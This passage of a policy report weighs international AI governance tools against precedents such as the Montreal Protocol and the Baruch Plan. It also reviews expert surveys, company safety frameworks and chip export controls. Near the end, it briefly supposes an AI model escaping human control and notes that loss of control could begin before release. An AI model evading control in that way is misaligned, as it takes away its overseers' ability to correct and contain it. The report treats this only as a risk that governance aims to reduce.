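This record is discouraging for people who hope that whistleblowers will expose secret AI projects. If Biopreparat had employed 50,000 people for all 16 years before Pasechnik defected, it would have produced one decisive informer in 800,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret project of 200 people would have a 0.025% chance of exposure each year, compared with 87% in the earlier example, which assumed that each person had a 1% chance of reporting it. The real chance today would surely be higher, because many of Biopreparat's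 staff didn't know the full purpose of their work, few could leave the country, and nobody was offering them a reward. But the size of the gap is a reason not to depend on informers alone, especially inside a closed state.

Biology resembles AI in several ways that make control harder. The equipment has many innocent uses, a dangerous project can fit inside an ordinary building, and the field changes quickly. Training a frontier model is easier to detect than growing bacteria, because it needs so many chips. Using a finished model to design a weapon is much closer to growing bacteria in how hard it is to detect.

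### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success of the four. Its members phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article that is otherwise pessimistic about environmental treaties. The main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies put in refrigerators and spray cans.

Several things made it easier to agree to phase out CFCs. A fairly small number of companies made them, and the largest, DuPont, could profit from selling substitutes. American officials estimated that the benefit of fewer skin cancers would be worth many times the cost of the phase-out, even if other countries did nothing. Unlike the two racing states in the earlier example, the United States therefore did not need to trust other countries to cut back too.

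The treaty also gave other countries reasons to join. Members stopped trading CFCs with non-members, and from 1991 a fund paid poorer countries to switch. When Russia and some of its neighbours missed their deadline in the 1990s, they received both pressure and money to close their factories. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. The scientists didn't need permission to inspect factories because the gas mixes into air that anyone can sample, but a secret AI training run produces no such trace.

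Private companies developed CFCs, as they now develop AI, but a big difference is that CFCs had substitutes. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold. Specialised AI systems for medicine or climate modelling could replace some uses of a general-purpose model, but nothing safer would give a government or company what it hopes to get from superintelligence.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of substances already on its list by a two-thirds vote that includes most rich and most poor members, and the decision binds all members without a new round of ratification. A similar rule could let an AI treaty lower its training cap each year as algorithms improve. But the United States and China would probably demand a veto, which would bring back the risk of deadlock.

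### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed handing control of the technology to an international authority. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. The authority would have controlled the raw materials and been the only body allowed to carry out dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator.

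The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and refused to give up its veto. Hatz reports that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. If the plan had failed halfway, the United States would have kept its bombs and expertise, while the Soviet Union would have exposed its territory to inspectors and delayed its own programme. Rising Cold War tension, secrecy and American domestic politics also weakened support. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

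Inspectors at the time could have concentrated on uranium, which was scarce and easy to recognise, and governments rather than private companies controlled nearly all the important work. The plan had these advantages over an AI treaty, but it failed because the two sides could not agree on who should take the first risk. China could similarly object that an AI speed limit would preserve the American lead. The draft halt avoids part of this problem because it gives both countries a veto and the same compute limit, although American developers would keep their better models.

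Agreement could be easier now than in 1946 for two reasons. China already has advanced models, so the United States has less of a monopoly to protect. And nobody has built a superintelligence, so neither side would have to surrender one. But the danger is also easier to dismiss because no superintelligence exists, whereas by 1946 people had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima.

The plan is also evidence that a shock can make radical ideas respectable. Hatz describes a period from 1944 to 1951 when powerful people seriously discussed giving up national control of nuclear technology. That period ended without an agreement, so a similar one after an AI disaster might not last long enough for governments to design a treaty from scratch.

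### What the cases support for AI

The nuclear treaties support the idea of enforcing a cap on AI training by controlling a physical input that inspectors can count. They don't show great powers giving up a technology that each expected to be decisive. The superpowers limited their arsenals only after both had enough weapons to deter an attack. A cap on AI training would require restraint earlier, when neither side can be sure of its position.

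The treaties also offer little guidance on how to end a temporary cap. Finke examined agreements including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none specified criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how an unhappy member may leave. For AI, Finke suggests a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safely raising the cap. Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. The draft halt requires twelve months' notice. A short notice period makes joining less risky for a country worried about outsiders, but gives the remaining members less time to react when one withdraws.

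Bans on weapons have held best where governments saw little military use for the weapon. This suggests that a ban on AI help with biological weapons, which most governments don't want anyone to have, is more likely to hold than limits on autonomous weapons or AI-driven cyberattacks, which several governments consider valuable. Biopreparat also shows that an unverified ban can leave honest members worse off, because they disarm while a cheater doesn't. A ban aimed at private developers would be less vulnerable to cheating, since governments can inspect their own companies, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

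None of the four treaties is a certification scheme, so the aviation, shipping and banking bodies are better evidence about certification. The success of trade treaties in the synthesis by Hoffman and colleagues is only weak evidence for it, because those treaties achieved commercial aims that members wanted anyway, while certification would use market access to achieve safety. The Montreal Protocol did restrict trade for a purpose other than trade, and the restrictions probably helped to make membership nearly universal. But its members also considered banning imports of goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. A ban on goods designed with the help of uncertified AI would face the same difficulty.

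## What experts and early AI rules show about effectiveness

Evidence from AI itself is more direct than comparisons with weapons or refrigerators, but there is much less of it. Experts can say what they expect a measure to do, and researchers can check whether companies and governments follow it and try to find out whether that makes anyone safer. A measure can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. For example, every developer might commission an outside audit, but the audits might still miss the danger.

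| Tool | What experts expect | Whether anyone follows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty limiting development | Views on whether a treaty would unify AI rules, but not on how much it would reduce risk | No such treaty exists; controls on chip exports are the nearest test |
| Ban on a use | Ratings of company policies against high-stakes uses | Records of which countries have rules and have acted against particular products |
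| Standard with certification | Ratings of audits, risk assessments and risk thresholds | Grades for companies' voluntary safety frameworks |
| Information sharing | Ratings of incident reporting | Counts of countries with working reporting systems |

Nobody has measured whether any of the four lowers existential risk.

### What experts expect to work

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed ratings. Of 303 invited specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, 76 completed the survey. They rated 27 measures for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, stating how far they agreed that each would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, CBRN and other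 serious threats to public health, and harmful bias.

| Measure | Share who agreed, depending on the risk | A common reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 70–91% | Some incidents are hard to define |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | A company's own assessors may favour release |
| Third-party audit before release | 62–87% | Auditors lack standard methods |
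| Intolerable-risk thresholds | 51–78% | Companies might not stop after crossing one |
| Prohibiting high-stakes applications | Mixed; outside the top eight measures | Hard to enforce, especially once weights are public |
| Registering large training runs | Outside the top eight measures | Does little unless a government can intervene |

When participants chose the ten measures that would work best together, they picked audits most often, with almost two thirds including them. In this survey, a threshold was a limit on risk or capability that a regulator or standards body would set, and developers had to be ready to halt development immediately if a model crossed it. Prohibiting high-stakes applications meant developers enforcing terms of use and checking their customers' identities, so the ratings provide little evidence on how well an international ban that also binds governments would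 work.

Several participants doubted that registering training runs would help with the four risks they were given, but some thought it could matter more for existential risk or laboratory accidents. Because loss of control was not one of the four, the low rating is weak evidence against including registration in a treaty on superintelligence.

Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This isolates what a measure could achieve, but it leaves out most of the problems that make AI rules difficult. The percentages are also shares of participants and don't measure the size of an effect, so someone who thinks audits would cut a risk by 5% could give the same answer as someone who expects 80%. The 76 participants weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, each percentage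 would have a margin of error of around ten points. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Two of the six researchers, including the lead author, had ties to KU Leuven, and the lead author also worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these questions.

Before the main survey, the team asked 15 people attending an AI conference to rate 37 measures. Risk thresholds ranked highest, but most participants did not rate any measure as extremely effective. One participant thought audits would be powerful only if somebody defined acceptable risk and stopped the release of models that failed. In the main survey, some experts suggested measures closer to the international proposals, such as export controls, on-site inspections and a consortium of governments to develop advanced AI, but nobody rated them.

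An earlier survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), found even broader support for safety measures. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 responded, and 98% of them agreed that leading AI companies should have third parties audit their models. Six other practices also reached 98% agreement, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Because respondents approved of nearly everything, the survey gives governments little help in choosing among the practices.

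The sample was also limited, because Schuett and colleagues chose people they considered knowledgeable and likely to take part. They asked what companies should do rather than what would work. Staff of the AI companies agreed with the statements more than academics did, perhaps because some of the practices came from what their employers already did or planned. The statement most like a speed limit, that companies should avoid big jumps in capability, was also the most disputed of the 50, with 16% rejecting it.

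The closest recent survey on international measures comes from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from April to June 2026. More than 70% of respondents thought a binding treaty would make AI governance more coherent, and more than 70% thought a serious accident would. When asked what might lead to a binding multilateral agreement, respondents most often answered a deal between the United States and China. But more than 80% expected governance in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than to coherent.

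"Fully coherent" here meant that all major countries followed common, enforced rules. A binding treaty would move the world in that direction almost by definition, so the answer is no evidence that the treaty's rules would be good, since countries could coherently enforce a limit that was far too high. The respondents were mostly foreign policy specialists, 84% were based in North America, and only 39% rated themselves as familiar with the technical side of AI. They also answered before the summits in Washington and Shenzhen. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, a shorter summary by Brandt and Segal, called a deal between the two powers "a dim prospect".

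Only the MIT-led risk survey produced numerical estimates of how much countermeasures might reduce risk. Its experts expected "pragmatic" efforts to cut the chance of catastrophe by 2030 from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts unspecified. One expert may have pictured better audits and another a treaty, so the reduction can't be attributed to any particular tool.

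### Whether companies keep their promises

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They agreed to define intolerable levels of risk. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those levels. On paper, this is a small version of the conditional treaty, but each company decides for itself whether its models meet the condition.

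Publication is the easiest part to check. The 16 original signatories had until February 2025 to publish their frameworks. That month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded all 16 and gave none of them more than a B- and six an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including the Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, still had not published a framework. Publishing a document is much easier than abandoning a model, so a 60% success rate is a poor start.

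The published frameworks are also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against risk-management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every point would score 54%. The scale is demanding for a young industry, and the scores don't measure how many of its promises a company keeps. The more serious finding is that many promises are too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company has kept them.

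In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Its framework had specified those safeguards in advance, which is some evidence that a voluntary promise can change what a company does. Google, by contrast, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety documents for it only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google said it was keeping them. The commitments ask for public transparency but set no clear deadline, so both sides could defend their position.

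The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) are equally loose about outside checks. They ask each company to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess whether it follows its own framework, so a company can comply by explaining that nobody does. A company can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped an earlier pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. A perfect record of following a framework means less if the company can relax the framework when it becomes inconvenient.

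Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as outside testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly done to keep them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which large developers share warnings, all scored at least 66%, while the other ten companies averaged about 41%. Companies that had signed earlier also scored higher.

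The forum may have helped its members score well, since it publishes technical advice on meeting such commitments. But its members are also among the largest developers, with more safety staff and more public attention, so they might have scored well without it. Studies that compare a treaty's members with non-members have the same weakness.

### Binding rules and national readiness

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models should eventually provide better evidence, since its AI Office can demand documents and the Commission can impose fines. In the summer of 2025, about two dozen companies, including most of the leading American developers, signed the voluntary code that accompanies the rules. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the first list of signatories had no Chinese companies.

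The results of enforcement will take longer to appear. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, and models that were already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The first large fine under the EU's data protection law, €50 million for Google, came about eight months after that law took effect, so four months of enforcement is too short a period to judge the AI rules. Even later, a low number of fines could mean either that developers comply or that officials aren't finding the breaches. To show which, regulators would need to publish how many models they examined and what they found.

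Some researchers compare countries instead of companies. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh studied 24 countries and found gaps in incident reporting. They used 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a law requires developers to report incidents, and grouped them into 22 indicators. They then gave each country one of five grades on every indicator, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The top two grades meant "relatively stable arrangements". The study does not combine the grades into a national score or rank the countries.

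Governments seem to have found it easier to write rules for AI than to build the means of applying them. Countries did best on laws, institutions and standards, where 51% of the grades were in the top two. For accountability, which includes rules for AI agents, open models and supply chains, the figure was 27%. Sixteen of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for setting standards, but only five had them for controlling how companies deploy AI.

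The grading method tries to distinguish between these. For the second-highest grade on incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of an incident that officials received or handled. This sensibly guards against laws that exist only on paper, but a country where no serious incident has happened can't show that it handled one, so it gets a lower grade than a country that had an accident and dealt with it. Similarly, a country can get the top grade on deployment only if officials have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system. A missing record also counts against a country, even if its government just doesn't publish such records.

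The writing group came mostly from Chinese institutions, and the study leaves out military AI. France, Germany and Italy all get credit for the same EU laws, so the 24 countries do not represent 24 independent attempts at regulation. More importantly, the grades measure readiness, not whether AI causes less harm in countries with better grades.

In the international debate, campaigners for red lines mostly want developers to prove before release that a model lacks a particular dangerous capability. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that existing laws in 20 jurisdictions cover the proposed red lines unevenly and often use a different type of rule. A government could therefore fully enforce its current AI laws without requiring such proof.

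### What chip export controls have achieved

No country has tried a cap on training compute, but since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its aim is to preserve its own lead, whereas a treaty would limit both countries. Even so, the restrictions test whether governments can keep chips away from a rich and determined country.

US export controls have only partly kept advanced AI chips out of China. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips that were legal to sell, and DeepSeek trained a leading model on about 2,000 of them. Washington banned those chips in 2023, and smuggling then became more important. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range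 reflects how little anyone can see of the trade.

Chinese developers have nevertheless been short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the chip embargo was a bigger problem for the company than money, and in late 2025 its researchers partly blamed a lack of computing power for training for the gap between their newest model and the best American ones. About 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers that Epoch AI had identified by early 2025 was in the United States, and about 15% was in China.

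Epoch AI put the average gap between the best American and Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, which is shorter than a fivefold shortage of compute would suggest. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer with a fifth of the compute needs almost 18 months of progress to make up the difference. National totals are a crude guide to what one developer can use, and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, learn from published research and train on the outputs of American models. These methods would help a country catch up under a treaty too, unless the treaty covered them.

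Nobody knows how much of the seven months is due to the controls. American companies would probably have bought more chips anyway, because they had more money to spend. The rules have also changed repeatedly, most notably when the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than those previously allowed. The controls probably delayed Chinese developers by some months, but there is no good evidence that the delay was as long as years.

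Export controls still slow China's developers down if smuggled chips make up a small part of the country's supply, but the same amount of smuggling could defeat a treaty that forbids large training runs. With 140,000 H100s in one place, running at half speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 17 days. Even the lowest smuggling estimate would matter for a treaty forbidding runs of this size, since 10,000 H100s would need only eight months, as shown earlier.

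Chip scarcity may also have pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which would make any cap on compute easier to evade later. But companies with plenty of chips also want efficient methods, so it is hard to say how much the controls contributed to these gains.

### Why nobody has measured the effect on existential risk

As with treaties meant to prevent nuclear war, nobody can observe what would have happened without the measure. All available data come from a world where the catastrophe has not happened.

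Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens doesn't help much in judging whether a treaty works. Suppose a treaty might cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, and an observer thinks it equally likely that the treaty does this or does nothing. The chance of ten safe years is about 95% if the treaty works and 90% if it doesn't, so after ten such years the observer's confidence in the treaty should rise from 50% to only about 51%. Those years would not prove that the treaty had succeeded or that it had never been necessary.

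Comparing countries does not solve the problem either, because developers usually sell much the same model everywhere. A European rule that makes a model safer may also protect people in Brazil. If a model escaped human control, it would endanger people in countries with strict and lax laws alike. Uuk and colleagues called for evidence on incident rates, costs and concrete safety outcomes to supplement expert opinion. Collecting that evidence is more realistic than measuring existential risk itself.

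### Outcomes that could stand in for it

Doctors often judge treatments by an outcome they can measure sooner than deaths, such as blood pressure, but improving that outcome doesn't always save lives. In the 1980s, they gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign. A trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths. An AI policy could fail in the same way if it improved a number that regulators watch without reducing the real danger.

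Researchers could count the dangerous capabilities that developers release, for example by running the same private tests on every new model and recording how many give real help with a biological weapon while their safeguards are on. If fewer models failed after a rule took effect, and models not covered by the rule did not improve, that would be good evidence that the rule worked against misuse. The tests should include models with public weights. If these match the best closed models after eight months, the closed models' safeguards provide about eight months of protection. Counting released capabilities is a worse measure for loss of control, which could begin before a model is released.

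Incidents are closer to actual harm, but the number of reports can rise when safety improves. Suppose 100 serious incidents happen in a year and companies report 20 of them. A new law prevents 40 incidents and raises the reporting rate to 50%. Reports go up from 20 to 30, although the true number of incidents has fallen by 40%. Regulators could correct for this by inspecting a random sample of companies' records to see how much goes unreported. They should also publish incidents relative to AI use, although the total matters more for catastrophe. If use triples and the incident rate halves, there will still be 50% more incidents.

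For treaties and export controls, the obvious outcome to measure is delay. Forecasters could predict in advance when models will pass certain tests with and without a limit, and then compare the dates. They would have to keep tracking progress after the limit ended. If developers kept buying chips during a one-year pause and then progressed at double speed for six months, they would make up half of the delay. A study should also record what researchers learned about controlling AI in the meantime.

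Regulators could get stronger evidence by randomly choosing which new models receive a deep audit, then counting the serious flaws that appear after release. But there are few frontier models, so the experiment would be small. Suppose flaws turned up in three of 15 audited models and six of 15 unaudited ones. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 43% of the time even if the audits did nothing. Several countries would have to pool their results for years to get a clear answer, and by then both the models and the audits would have changed.
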